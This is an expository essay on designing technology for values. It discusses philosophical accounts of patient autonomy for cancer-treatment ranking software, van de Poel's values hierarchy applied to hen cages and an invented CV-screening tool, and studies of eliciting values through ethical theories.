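The standard objection is that endorsement leads to an infinite regress. If a desire is a person's own only because a second-order desire endorses it, something must make the second-order desire their own too, and a third-order desire would raise the same problem. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two replies. Frankfurt's reply is structural, and Scanlon notes that in later articles it relies on the person identifying wholeheartedly with some of their desires. In Dworkin's procedural reply,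 the regress stops if the person reflected without distorting influences.

Dworkin's reply is more useful to a design team, because the team can check for haste and pressure but not for wholeheartedness. Vice argues that Dworkin's conditions are not sufficient for autonomy. They may still be enough for software, which must avoid interfering with a patient's reflection but need not certify that she is autonomous.

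### Having real options

Joseph Raz held that autonomy depends on a person's situation as well as their mind. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises his conditions as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. One of Raz's examples is a man who has fallen into a pit. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, adds the assumption that nobody pushed or tricked him. The man can still think clearly, but all his choices are trivial, so he can't lead his life on his own terms.

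Some philosophers object that autonomy is a matter of psychology and does not strictly require options, since a person with hardly any options might be happy with the one they have. Wall replies with the example of someone who leads the life they want but has no control over whether they get it. That life suits them, but they have not shaped it. The medical equivalent would be a doctor who correctly guesses which treatment his patient would choose and never mentions the others.

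The software's list therefore has to contain real alternatives, such as palliative care alone or a clinical trial at another hospital. The team should look for variety as well as number, because ten chemotherapy schedules that differ by a few days hardly widen the choice. The team also has to check that patients can get the treatments listed. IBM let hospitals adapt Watson to local guidelines and available drugs, but the systematic review found that agreement with clinicians was generally lower where access to the recommended therapies was limited.

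A longer list of options is not always better for autonomy. Wall points to options that entice people away from what they had decided to do, such as the sirens' songs in the story of Ulysses, an extreme case. A patient who has resolved to stop treatment might be drawn back by an experimental drug with a tiny chance of a cure. Yet Wall also thinks people have an interest in revising their plans when new options appear, so the team can't simply hide the drug. It could ask the patient beforehand whether she wants to hear about experimental treatments, and let her change her answer later. This would also respect Wall's point that people lead their own lives partly by making commitments that close off options.

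Raz held that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of what is good, a claim that *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* considers too strong. A hospital that designed a system around this claim might leave out choices it disapproved of, perhaps including the choice to refuse treatment altogether.

### Depending on other people

Early feminist writers distrusted autonomy because it seemed to glorify the self-sufficient man. Others have since tried to rescue the idea with *relational* accounts. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, quoted in Baumann (2008), write that these accounts share the conviction that people are socially embedded and form their identities within relationships, under the influence of race, class, gender and ethnicity. The essays in *Relational autonomy* (Mackenzie and Stoljar, 2000) examine how oppression can damage a person's capacity for autonomy, including by damaging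 their sense of their own worth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* divides relational accounts into two kinds. On causal accounts, relationships help people become autonomous or prevent it. On constitutive accounts, social conditions are part of what autonomy is, so a person dominated by others lacks autonomy however clearly she thinks.

The hardest case for Frankfurt is the "Deferential Wife", an example from the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job, and counts her own interests as less important than his. If she had cancer, she might choose treatment A only because her husband wanted her to live as long as possible. Because she seems to embrace this role wholeheartedly, she appears to be autonomous on Frankfurt's account.

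*Strong substantive* accounts rule out some choices by their content, so a preference for subservience can never be autonomous. Critics object that such accounts deny that people are autonomous because of what they choose, and could encourage a doctor to overrule them for their own good. Uma Narayan warns against treating women who live under constraining customs as dupes of patriarchy. She describes a community of Sufi women in India who know that seclusion limits their education and movement but also see benefits in veiling, such as higher standing among other Muslim women.

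Weaker relational accounts avoid most of this problem by focusing on the person's attitude to herself. Some require self-respect, while Andrea Westlund requires that a person be answerable to others for her commitments, even if these subordinate her. A clinician could apply this by asking the patient why her husband's wishes count for so much, without treating any particular answer as a failure. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, concludes that relational accounts are valuable even though their defenders have not settled such disputes.

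A relational account would require the treatment software to involve the patient's family. The software could record whom she wants in the conversation and produce a summary for them to read together. Since relationships can also suppress a person's views, it should ask her at least one question when she is alone.

### Autonomy as a psychological need

Psychologists study autonomy as something people experience. In Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, autonomy is one of three basic psychological needs, along with competence and relatedness. People experience it when they act willingly, for reasons they accept, and they lose it when they act under pressure. Autonomy does not require independence, so a patient who follows her doctor's advice because she agrees with it is acting autonomously.

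Rafael Calvo, Dorian Peters and colleagues, including Ryan, brought the theory into technology design. Designers can use their framework to check whether a product supports psychological needs at several points, including the decision to adopt it, its interface, the task it serves and the user's life as a whole. The treatment software might do well on its interface but badly on adoption, if its controls are a pleasure to use but the hospital never asked the patient whether she wanted a computer involved. She must therefore be able to decline to use it, the software must explain why it is asking each question, and the hospital must find out afterwards whether she felt pressured.

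One objection to relying on felt autonomy is that people can feel free when they are not. A doctor who steers a patient skilfully may leave her feeling strongly that she decided for herself. Looking beyond the interface partly answers this, because pressure she didn't notice during the consultation may lead her to regret the decision months later. But that depends on her finding out about the pressure, and she may never do so. A questionnaire about felt autonomy therefore can't replace Dworkin's question about what influenced her.

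### Being judged by resemblance

*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020), the roadmap that uses Halbertal's list of dignity violations, adds *autonomy over self-representation*, which is people's freedom to define themselves and their aspirations. The paper argues that *data determinism* threatens this freedom. Under data determinism, an organisation judges people by what an algorithm predicts they might do or become, and disregards what they have done and intend to do.

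Even an accurate score can violate this kind of autonomy. Suppose police rearrest 30 of every 100 people with a certain record within two years. A risk score of 30% for each of them is accurate, but a court that uses it to detain them all holds the conduct of 30 against the other 70. A man who has cut off his old friends and found a job can't change his score unless the software takes those changes into account.

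People also have to agree on what a system should predict before they can call it accurate. Aizenberg and van den Hoven give the example of an algorithm that assesses employees' performance. If staff can't contest the definition of a good employee it uses, they have to fit that definition, even when doing so goes against their personality and wishes. The researchers conclude that people need to know when an algorithm is profiling them, receive reasons they can understand, and be able to challenge the result.

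This argument still allows software to estimate survival from the records of similar patients, as medicine always does, because a patient has no special authority over how her tumour will respond to a drug. But she does have authority over what she wants from the time she has left, so the software should ask her for her priorities. If 80% of patients over 75 chose treatment B, software that put B first for every 76-year-old would be right four times out of five, but it would not have asked any of them. If the patient is unconscious and nobody knows her wishes, a prediction may still be better than a stranger's guess.

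### Adjustable rankings and a way to test them

McDougall's remedy is *value-flexible* design, in which each patient's values determine the ranking. In the invented example, the patient would set *w* herself. McDougall contrasts this with value sensitive design, whose case studies mostly build in values that a whole community shares. But McDougall also mentions a precedent from that tradition, an urban planning simulation whose designers did not favour any group's values in advance and let the people in a dispute compare plans by the values that mattered most to them.

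Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, see less of a contrast between value flexibility and value sensitive design, and treat flexibility as a group of technical options within that approach. This seems right, because a team can hold one value fixed for all patients, that they decide according to their own values, and build an adjustable ranking to support it.

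Debrabander and Mertes also use Jonathan Pugh's theory of rational autonomy to make the complaint about Watson more precise. Pugh separates *decisional* autonomy, which concerns how a person makes a decision, from *practical* autonomy, which concerns their ability to act on it. How Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, and how it produces knowledge might affect practical autonomy. For instance, if the trials behind a ranking recorded survival but not whether patients could keep working, a patient who cared most about continuing to work could not use the ranking to pursue that aim, whatever settings the software offered her.

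Debrabander and Mertes also propose estimating Watson's effect on autonomy by measuring *value-congruence*, or how well a patient's choice fits what she says matters to her. Researchers use this measure to study patient decision aids, which are leaflets or programs that help people choose between treatments. If the patient sets *w* at 0.1, treatment A is worth 18.6 and treatment B 19.1, so only choosing B would be congruent. A hospital could give some patients a fixed ranking and others an adjustable one, and compare how often each group's choices fit their stated values.

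A low score would not always mean that the software had failed, because a patient may change her mind as she learns more. A high score would not prove that she was autonomous, since the doctor who correctly guesses his patient's wishes and mentions no alternatives would get a perfect score. Value-congruence therefore works best alongside a record of which options the patient saw and whether anyone hurried her.

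### Where the requirements conflict

Offering a patient more options leaves less time to reflect on them, because each additional treatment takes time to explain and some cancers do not allow weeks to think. Software could ease this conflict by freeing doctors from searching the literature, which is one of the reasons Di Nucci and colleagues consider for using it. But this helps the patient only if the hospital uses the saved time for longer consultations rather than more appointments.

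Involving the family can conflict with protecting the patient's reflection from outside influence. Suppose she sets *w* at 0.1 when she is alone and at 0.9 when her daughter is in the room. Treatment B ranks first at 0.1, and A ranks first at 0.9, by 23.4 to 19.9. Someone who follows Dworkin would suspect that the daughter's presence had pressured her. A relational theorist might answer that the figure she chose alone is the misleading one, because she thinks of her remaining months as time with her daughter. The software can't rank by both figures, and an average would represent neither answer. It could keep both and alert the clinician that the order had changed, so that the clinician can ask her about it in private.

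An adjustable ranking can also force information on a patient who does not want it. Debrabander (2026) examines the right not to know in the care of people with metastatic breast cancer, whose scans sometimes reveal things that nobody was looking for. The paper compares three accounts of patient autonomy, including Pugh's. The more demanding accounts make it harder for a patient to refuse some of these findings autonomously, but they do not make it impossible. Debrabander concludes that clinicians have a strong reason to ask for patients' consent before disclosing such findings, which they do not currently do. The ranking software could follow the same principle by asking the patient how she feels about side effects, using her answer to order the treatments, and showing her how many months she can expect to live only if she asks.

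## How does a team get from a value to a design requirement?

The requirements for the cancer software were derived informally from conceptions of autonomy, so a colleague who disliked a requirement would have struggled to find where the reasoning went wrong. In van de Poel's values hierarchy, designers write down each step from value to norm to design requirement and give a reason for it. He introduced the hierarchy in 2013, using cages for laying hens as an example.

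### From welfare to square centimetres

Battery cages produce eggs cheaply, but when the public began to care about the hens as well, legislators had to decide what animal welfare meant for a cage. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour in natural conditions, answered that hens need to do things such as lay in a nest, scratch, bathe in dust and rest on a perch. Each need became a norm for cage design. In a lecture reported by the Delft Design for Values Institute, Van de Poel traced the norm of enough living space to two requirements, at least 450 cm² of floor per hen (about three quarters of an A4 sheet) and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. These requirements are specific enough for an inspector to check with a tape measure, whereas "welfare" and "enough living space" are not.

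The figures are now out of date. The EU has prohibited conventional battery cages since 2012, according to Compassion in Food Business' *Laying hens business case for a cage free transition* (2024). The "enriched" cages that replaced them have nests, perches and a scratching area, and must provide 750 cm² per hen.

Going down the hierarchy takes two kinds of step. The step from value to norm turns a judgement of worth, such as "welfare is good", into an instruction to a farmer, such as "a hen should have enough space". The step from norm to requirement makes that instruction more specific about where it applies, what it aims at and what someone has to do.

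Neither step is a deduction, because a person can agree that hens should be able to dustbathe and reject every figure in the law without contradicting herself. More facts narrow the choice of figure but don't determine it. *Position note on enriched cages* (2024), from the animal welfare campaign group CIWF, gives the average space a hen needs for dustbathing as 1,190 cm². Ten hens in an enriched cage of the minimum size share 7,500 cm². One can bathe while the other nine have about 700 cm² each, but all ten would need 11,900 cm² to bathe at once. Whether a cage must allow that depends on what people owe to hens, and measuring more hens would not settle it.

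A value may have several defensible specifications, but some are plainly bad. Van de Poel's 2013 paper requires each norm to be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together to be a sufficient one. A norm that farms should publish photographs of their cages would respond to shoppers' curiosity more than to the hens' welfare, so it would not be appropriate. A norm that hens should have plenty of space would be appropriate, but insufficient if no norm also required a nest. A team can look for insufficiency by imagining a system that meets every norm and asking how it could still violate the value.

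The hierarchy also helps people locate a disagreement. In FAWC's *Opinion on enriched cages for laying hens*, British government advisers describe concerns that hens in these cages remain confined and may lack the space to forage, dustbathe and move about, but add that these problems may come more from layout, internal features and colony size than from anything inherent in enriched cages. If they are right, designers can keep the norms and revise the requirements. Someone who thinks confinement itself is wrong disagrees at a higher level of the hierarchy, so no change of layout will resolve their objection.

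### The reasons going up

Moving up the hierarchy gives the reason for each element. A farmer installs a perch *for the sake of* rest, and provides rest for the sake of welfare. Van de Poel also suggests starting at the bottom, with the requirements of an existing design, and asking what each one is for. This can uncover an unstated value, such as the preference for long survival in Watson's ranking of cancer treatments.

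"For the sake of" covers four relations, which Aizenberg and van den Hoven take from the 2013 paper. The CV-screening tool could include all of them:

- A lower element can be a *means* to a higher one. Human re-review is a means to correcting a mistaken rejection.
- It can be a *goal that contributes* to the higher one. Reading CVs with unusual layouts correctly is a goal in its own right, and reaching it contributes to a fair assessment.
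- It can *enable* the higher one without contributing directly. Telling applicants that software scored them corrects no mistakes, but they can't contest a score they have never heard of.
- It can *remove an obstacle*. Taking the time limit off the application form does this for someone who uses a screen reader.

Labelling how a requirement relates to a value helps a team see what else it needs. For example, telling job applicants about the software is an enabling condition because it lets them complain, but that is no use if the employer ignores every complaint. The label does not prove that the requirement serves the value. Even if dignity matters a great deal, it does not support adding a particular button that does nothing for anyone's dignity.

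Aizenberg and van den Hoven use privacy as an example. In some settings, stakeholders may take privacy to mean that people give informed consent to the use of their data, that the data stays confidential, and that people can have it erased. Informed consent then leads to a requirement for *positive opt-in*, which means the system needs a person's explicit permission, so a pre-ticked box would not be enough. Confidentiality leads to a requirement for homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with data while it remains encrypted.

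In another setting the same norms could be insufficient or irrelevant. Suppose the screening tool asks applicants to opt in to automated scoring and discards the applications of those who refuse. Every applicant it scores has ticked the box, so the tool meets the requirement. But it doesn't meet the norm, because people who need a job have hardly consented freely.

### Choosing a conception first

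A hierarchy that begins with consent already assumes a particular conception of privacy. The Delft Design for Values Institute's article on the lecture points out that the three-level diagram has no place for this choice, and proposes a fourth level for conceptions, between values and norms. It also asks whether another conception of animal welfare would have produced different norms, which is very likely. Van de Poel's 2013 paper mentions that welfare could be defined by how animals feel and measured by, for example, their stress. A team using that definition might test hens for stress hormones before deciding whether they needed perches. Van de Poel also questions the ethologists' conception, because natural behaviour may be a poor standard. If people in natural conditions felt a need to kill, that would not make killing part of human welfare.

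Van de Poel calls this earlier step *conceptualisation*. It is largely independent of the setting, whereas specification requires knowledge of the setting. He shows what depends on it with a health app and three conceptions of privacy:

| Conception of privacy | What the app's designers would do |
|---|---|
| Secrecy: others do not know the information | Collect as little as possible, store it anonymously if they can, and delete it after a time |
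| Control: people decide who gets which data, and for what | Build an interface for making and revising these decisions, and a database that keeps track of them |
| Contextual integrity: data go only where people find it fitting, such as to a doctor but not to an employer | Establish the norms of the setting beforehand and build them into the flow of data |

If a patient wanted to send her records to her employer, an app designed to give her control over them would let her, but one designed for contextual integrity might stop her.

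Once a team has listed the conceptions of a value, it needs a way to choose between them. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) propose one in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*. *Conceptual engineering* is the deliberate design and evaluation of concepts, and in their version the best conception is the one that best serves the function people need the concept to serve. A team first works out what function the concept currently serves for the people who use it. It then asks whether the concept should serve that function, and may decide to drop the concept altogether, as Macklin wanted to do with dignity. If the team keeps the concept, it looks for the conception that best serves the function in the new setting. This may be one already used there, one from another field, or one the team creates.

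Their example of autonomous weapons shows how much can depend on this choice. Many people think someone must be responsible for what such a weapon does, and that nobody can be responsible without control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow took control to require the ability to causally influence the system, which a fully autonomous weapon rules out. Johannes Himmelreich proposed that an outcome need only track a person's decisions, meaning that in all relevantly similar situations it would occur if she gave a certain order and would not occur if she didn't. Engineers can try to build a weapon that meets Himmelreich's condition, but under Sparrow's they should not try, because no autonomous design could meet it.

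Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven apply the whole method to freedom on a social media network. Freedom could mean that users face no external obstacles, or that they can direct their own lives. Neither conception would require a change in the company's power over its users, because a company that leaves them alone now could still interfere later. They therefore borrow *freedom as non-domination* from political philosophy. On this conception, a slave with a lenient master is still unfree, because the master can withdraw the slave's privileges at any time.

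The weak point is how they establish the function. They consider a proper investigation beyond the scope of their paper and assume that calling people free serves to indicate that they stand in a desirable relation to the powerful. Defining the function in terms of power almost settles the choice in favor of non-domination. Someone who thought the word's function was to pick out people who can get on with their own projects would choose a different conception. The disagreement is now about functions instead of conceptions. This is still useful to a team, because recruiters and applicants can discuss what they need a word to do without having read any political philosophy.

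### A roadmap with dignity at the root

Aizenberg and van den Hoven take the highest values in their roadmap for AI from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because they regard it as the most widely shared and institutionalised set of values among the member states. They treat the Charter's rights as values to design for, separately from how courts interpret them, so a team could arrive at requirements that go beyond the law. They also expect other cultures and political systems to choose other values.

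Dignity is at the root, since the Charter's official explanations call it the real basis of fundamental rights, and the violations Halbertal describes make it somewhat more specific. Next come freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life, which each serve dignity. Below these are privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and safety, which are more familiar from AI ethics. One of these can serve several higher values. For example, privacy supports freedom, and it also supports equality, because an employer who can't find out that an applicant is pregnant can't hold it against her.

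Solidarity is the least familiar of these values in discussions of AI. The Charter recognises people's entitlement to support in circumstances such as illness, old age and the loss of a job. Aizenberg and van den Hoven worry that an algorithm comparing a person with a statistical population ignores what such an event means in her life. They also consider a bus company that could profitably replace its whole fleet with self-driving vehicles at once. Many drivers would lose their jobs with little chance of retraining, while a gradual replacement would leave time to prepare them for other work. Here solidarity leads to a requirement on how quickly the company replaces its fleet, which is separate from the specifications for the vehicles themselves.

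The roadmap deliberately leaves everything below the level of privacy and similar values to stakeholders in each setting, and most of the difficult work of turning values into requirements happens there. It also leaves open who should choose the stakeholders, how to tell whether they agree, how many rounds of work are enough, and whether an outside body should certify the process. After a team has worked through all four branches, it can still use dignity, the root value, as a final check for anything it missed.

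### An activity's goal and its practice

A team also has to decide how much of an activity to hand over to a machine. For this, Aizenberg and van den Hoven use an approach developed by the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio and colleagues, which separates an activity's goal from the practice of carrying it out.

The goal of lifting a patient out of a hospital bed is to move her safely into a wheelchair, and a robot might do this well. But when a carer lifts her, the two of them also develop a relationship. The patient may value it for its own sake, and it makes her more likely to be honest about her symptoms and take her medication. If the team wrote requirements only for the goal, such as angle, speed and load, the robot could meet them all and the hospital would still have lost that relationship.

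The other example is a university that wants software to advise students on their courses. The goal is a curriculum that fits a student's specialisation, past courses and grades. In the practice of advising, a counsellor gets to know the student, draws out interests beyond her comfort zone and supports her when she is anxious. The university could let software check which courses she is eligible for and leave the conversation to the counsellor.

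A team should check that a practice exists before protecting it. A carer who lifts thirty patients in a shift may have no time to form a bond with any of them, and some patients might prefer being lifted by a machine to being lifted by a stranger. The team would learn more from observing a ward than from reasoning about what care ideally involves.

Stakeholders may find that none of the proposed systems meets important norms. Aizenberg and van den Hoven hope this will prompt someone to invent a better system. If no one does, they want the team to recognise that AI would be harmful in that setting and to reject it, just as regulators refuse to certify an unsafe aircraft. The hierarchy then records which norm the system failed and which right that norm served.

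A hierarchy can support this kind of refusal by showing that a product fails its own norms, but a product that meets them all may still not be worth making. At the lecture in Delft, someone asked whether designers who care about animal welfare should refuse to design battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that what to design is an important moral question but said that his approach does not cover it.

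### An illustration: the CV-screening tool

The following hierarchy is a made-up example. An employer receives 2,000 applications, and its software rejects 1,800 and passes 200 to a recruiter. The team wants "dignity" to refer to treatment that applicants could justly resent even if the best candidate got the job. It therefore starts from intrinsic dignity and asks what it would mean to treat applicants as if they had none.

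| Level | What the team writes | What the step loses |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Dignity | |
| Conception | The employer treats each applicant as a person who can answer for herself, and never merely as a record to sort | Other accounts of dignity, including religious ones |
| Norm A | An applicant can answer the reason for her rejection while the job is still open | Applicants who are too discouraged to reply |
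| Requirements for A | The rejection message states which job criterion she failed and links to a reply form, open for ten working days. A recruiter who has not seen her score spends ten minutes on her CV and reply, can reinstate her, and writes back. The employer fills no post before then | Reasons that fit no single criterion, and the chance to talk to someone |
| Test for A | Recruiters reinstate at least 90 of 100 wrongly rejected test applicants and at most 10 of 100 rightly rejected ones | Whether the recruiter's answer is considerate |
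| Norm B | The employer judges an applicant on what she actually submitted | Abilities that do not appear in a CV |
| Requirements for B | Before scoring, the software shows her the data it has extracted and lets her correct them. The form works with a screen reader and has no time limit | The effort of correcting a machine's mistakes |
| Test for B | Ten screen-reader users each submit a CV and correct a planted error without help | Disabilities that the ten users do not have |

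The test for norm A needs both wrongly and rightly rejected applicants, because a recruiter who reinstated everyone would pass a test with only the first group, and one who upheld every rejection would pass a test with only the second. A recruiter who tossed a coin would reinstate about 50 of the 100 applicants in each group and fail on both. Passing does not prove a 90% success rate, because a result of exactly 90 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 83% to 94%. The team chose the threshold, which does not follow from the norm, and should explain why it will tolerate one uncorrected mistake in ten.

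The ten minutes allowed for each review are as much a part of the design as the software. If a tenth of the rejected applicants reply, recruiters will have 180 reviews to do, which takes 30 hours. If the employer sets aside only one eight-hour day, they will have less than three minutes for each.

A bigger problem is that this test measures only how well recruiters correct errors. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment seemed to want re-review for other reasons too, so the test may miss much of what applicants care about. The team could also have an outsider read 50 real replies from applicants alongside the recruiters' answers and judge whether each answer addresses the applicant's point. Two outsiders may disagree, but this check is closer to the conception than a count of reinstatements.

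Colleagues can also reject the norm. Under norm A, software alone decides the outcome for the 1,620 rejected applicants who do not reply. A colleague may think a person must read every application before the employer rejects it. That would take 300 hours at ten minutes per application. The employer would then have to pay for those hours, change the norm, or conclude that it should not let software reject anyone.

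### What two 2026 papers find missing

Few teams document their steps in this much detail. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, searched for studies that applied value sensitive design to AI without altering the method, and found 37. Of these, 21 included conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, but only one reported repeating any phase of the design, although repetition is supposed to be central to the method. Most technical investigations translated values into requirements, but few described how. Researchers typically wrote that they had turned a value into norms, perhaps adding that other translations were possible. A few studies used values hierarchies.

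These results come from a narrow sample, because Cociancig and Heuer searched abstracts in one database and excluded work that adapted the method. Teams may also have repeated phases without reporting it. Still, readers of most of these studies could not work out why a requirement was included. It matters for the screening tool that dignity is not among the thirteen values on value sensitive design's starting list, and that none of the 37 studies addressed universal usability, which is on the list. The blind job seekers interviewed by Imteyaz and colleagues often lacked universal usability.

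Cociancig and Heuer want teams to replace the translation step with sturdier methods or at least validate it, for instance by comparing the design with existing systems or collecting feedback on mock-ups. They also ask researchers to record their own values before they start. Their two worked cases, a self-driving car and a psychotherapy chatbot, are project plans without results, but the advice takes little effort to try. The screening team could show applicants a mock rejection message and ask what they would do next. If most of them took the reply link for an empty formality, the team would learn, before anyone wrote the software, that its requirement had failed.

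*Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, is mainly about trade-offs and upkeep. A *value-critical system*, such as a credit-scoring or health-tracking system, is one whose design, operation and acceptance depend centrally on how well it fits stakeholders' values. The paper credits value sensitive design with finding out what people value, but argues that it leaves those values qualitative, offers little help in weighing one group's values against another's, and largely stops when the design is finished.

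It also makes a criticism of human oversight that applies directly to hiring. When software determines which options people see, they may appear to be in control even though the software has already made much of the decision. If software narrows 2,000 applications to 200, the recruiter never sees the other 1,800 unless those applicants reply. A requirement that "a human makes the final choice" would be easy to test, but it would leave most rejections to the software.

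Herrmann and colleagues want systems to represent the diversity of stakeholders' values, make those values explicit and traceable, support negotiation over trade-offs, be evaluated by their behavior, and adapt as values change. They call these design requirements, but in a values hierarchy they would be norms. Nobody could yet test whether a system "supports negotiation", and Herrmann and colleagues leave applying the requirements to real systems for future work.

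Upkeep is still a gap, because a hierarchy drawn up before launch can go out of date. Van de Poel gives the example of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera. People felt that the glasses invaded their privacy even when the camera was not recording, so designers who had thought only about information also had to think about privacy in physical space. A specification can also fail when nobody's values change. If applicants started using language models to write their replies, the share who reply might rise from 10% to 60%, and recruiters would have 1,080 reviews to do instead of 180. At ten minutes each, those would take 180 hours. The employer would probably shorten the reviews while still promising in the rejection message that a person will consider the reply. To prevent this, the team could name someone to monitor the number of replies and the time recruiters spend on each, with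 the authority to stop automatic rejections when the reviews fall below ten minutes.

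## What does ethical theory help a design team to notice?

The values hierarchy for the CV-screening tool began with dignity because the word was already in the team's instructions. A hierarchy can't help a team notice a value that nobody has put at the top, and ready-made lists of values omit some too. A team could ask stakeholders what matters to them, though critics object that the answers are mere preferences. Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann, at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, tried having designers examine a product from the viewpoints of utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology.

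### Three questions about a teddy bear

In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, 71 master's students in information systems each analysed one of three products. Twelve analysed an app that assigns food deliveries to bicycle couriers, and 24 analysed a smart teddy bear for children aged two to nine. The other 35 worked in 18 teams, nearly all pairs, on a real start-up's telemedicine platform, where a general practitioner sees patients by video and refers them to specialists whom other doctors recommend.

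After six hours of lectures on the theories, the students answered one question from each theory, always in the same order. They wrote down every effect they could think of and named the value it related to. They listed 1,471 good and bad effects, of which 1,264 concerned a value or a virtue. The rest concerned emotions, such as loneliness, or personal abilities, such as skill with technology.

| Theory | What the students had to answer | Value ideas | Different values | Most common kind |
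|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | What could happen to direct and indirect stakeholders if many people used the product? | 583 | 78 | Instrumental values (47.3%), just ahead of intrinsic ones (46.7%) |
| Virtue ethics | Which virtues or vices could widespread use bring out in them? | 386 | 79 | Virtues (66.3%) |
| Deontology | Which of your own principles, if you would want them as universal laws, would widespread use support or harm? | 295 | 74 | Intrinsic values (56.9%) |

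The utilitarian question produced the most ideas but hardly any more variety. On average, students named each value about seven times when answering the utilitarian question and about four times when answering the deontological one. For every product, at least half of the utilitarian analyses included health and privacy, which are already prominent in public debate.

When asked about character, students raised effects that people rarely discuss. Some thought a child whose digital companion was always there might lose courage, and others thought long video sessions might make doctors more considerate. Part of the pattern in the table follows from the wording, since people who have to name virtues will do so. But only about 6% of the answers to the utilitarian question concerned virtues, so a team that asks only about consequences will probably hear little about character.

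Dignity and autonomy did not come up often. A table in the draft that Bednar and Spiekermann submitted to the journal lists every value that at least a fifth of the students or teams named. Dignity and autonomy each appear in it once. Four of the 18 teams named dignity in the deontological analysis of the telemedicine platform, and 3 of the 12 students named autonomy in the utilitarian analysis of the courier app. If each team has a 4 in 18 chance of thinking of dignity, there is a 28% chance that five teams working independently would all miss it.

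All three questions drew attention mainly to individuals. About half of the value ideas concerned individual well-being, and 10.5% concerned social values such as community or cooperation. Only 1.1%, or about 14 ideas, concerned environmental values. The paper reports just one of these values, a greener city with couriers on bicycles instead of in cars, but the draft's table shows that a quarter of the students who analysed the teddy bear also mentioned environmental protection. None of the questions mentioned nature, so a team could add one that does.

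### What the study could not separate

The deontological question always came last, when students had already written many of their ideas. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) reports the same total of 1,264 value ideas but also counts how many were new to the student or team. Utilitarianism added 9.3 new ideas per analysis, virtue ethics 5.9 and deontology 2.5. Across the 54 analyses, about 135 of the 295 deontological ideas were therefore new. The repeats may show that a value matters from more than one viewpoint, or only that students remembered what they had written earlier.

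However, the order in which the theories were used probably does not explain the whole difference. In a small pilot study, deontology was used second and still produced the fewest ideas. It also produced the fewest in another pilot, in which separate groups each used one theory. The pilots support the ranking by number of ideas, but not the finding that deontology favours intrinsic values.

A bigger problem is that no group worked without a theory, for comparison. People who have never studied ethical theory can list a product's good and bad consequences, and three prompts of any kind may produce more ideas than one. The students also received course credit for the exercise and later took an exam on it, which gave them a reason to produce the kinds of answers the lectures had described.

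One short question also cannot cover a whole theory. The students only had to list consequences, but a utilitarian has to weigh them against one another. The deontological question used Kant's test of universal law but left out his principle against treating people merely as means. A team looking for threats to dignity could ask whom the product treats merely as means. For the courier app, that question might have led more students to consider the riders.

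Finally, the students were not couriers, children or patients. Their worry that a teddy bear might weaken a child's courage is a hypothesis, and no parent or child had a chance to say whether it was plausible. The study shows that people with technical training can quickly produce many such hypotheses when they have different questions to answer, but it can't show that these are true or include the harms that matter most to the people affected.

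### Against ordinary product planning

*The Power of Ethics* compares the ethical questions with product roadmapping, in which a company plans future features by considering new technology, competitors and customers' presumed needs. The same 71 students did both, drawing up a roadmap for their product several weeks before the ethics exercise.

The roadmaps contained an average of 5.4 value ideas each, and the ethical questions added another 17.8. Technical values such as IT security and ease of use made up 62% of the value ideas in the roadmaps but only 5% of those in the ethical analyses. No roadmap mentioned a possible harm, whereas the ethical analyses listed an average of ten each.

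The absence of harms from the roadmaps is weak evidence for ethical theory, because only the ethics exercise asked for harms. A plain instruction may achieve a good deal without theory. The telemedicine teams had to list direct and indirect stakeholders before they drew up their roadmaps. Those roadmaps mentioned 3.9 stakeholder groups on average, compared with 1.4 for the courier app and 1.6 for the teddy bear. Bednar (2023), in *Bridging ethics and technology design*, a doctoral dissertation on the same research, suggests that making the list may have caused the difference. Other explanations are possible, because the telemedicine teams also had a different product, a partner and an online form. A fairer comparison would give another group equal time and ask it, without any philosophy, whom the product affects and how it could help or harm them.

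Students always did the roadmap first, so Bednar and Spiekermann counted an idea from the ethics exercise only if the same student or team had not already had it. Excluding repeats makes the difference in the number of ideas more convincing, although the students also knew the product better by the second exercise. But it also favours the ethical questions on originality, measured by how few others had the same idea. Students had often already put common ideas such as IT security in their roadmaps, so mostly rarer ones were left to count. The originality scores, 0.60 for the ethical questions and 0.30 for the roadmaps, therefore probably exaggerate the difference.

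The researchers treated every value idea as potentially relevant and did not rate how serious or likely the harms were. The courier app resembled Foodora, a delivery company that journalists later criticised for low hourly wages and tough policies towards its riders. Comparing the students' lists with complaints like these would be a better test of foresight than counting ideas.

### Finding harms and investing anyway

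Bednar also asked the students whether they would invest in their product, first after the roadmap and then after each ethical analysis. For the courier app and the teddy bear, about 90% would have invested after the roadmap, and between 50% and 60% at the end. Among the 18 telemedicine teams, 13 would have invested after the roadmap and 15 would have invested in the improved design at the end, although 16 of the teams had found harms using all three theories.

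One team listed 11 harms and 8 benefits in its virtue-ethical analysis, then justified investing by the benefits alone. Another, in explaining its decision, called the company a forerunner of a "revolutionized medical system" and did not mention its own ethical findings. Other teams weighed harms against benefits, but Bednar concludes that many had a bias towards new technology. The start-up's chief executive had presented the platform to them in person, which may have contributed.

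Investing in a product with known harms can be reasonable, because one large benefit may outweigh eleven small harms and designers can prevent some harms altogether. Many teams never explained why the harms they had found were acceptable, and that is better evidence of bias than the decision to invest.

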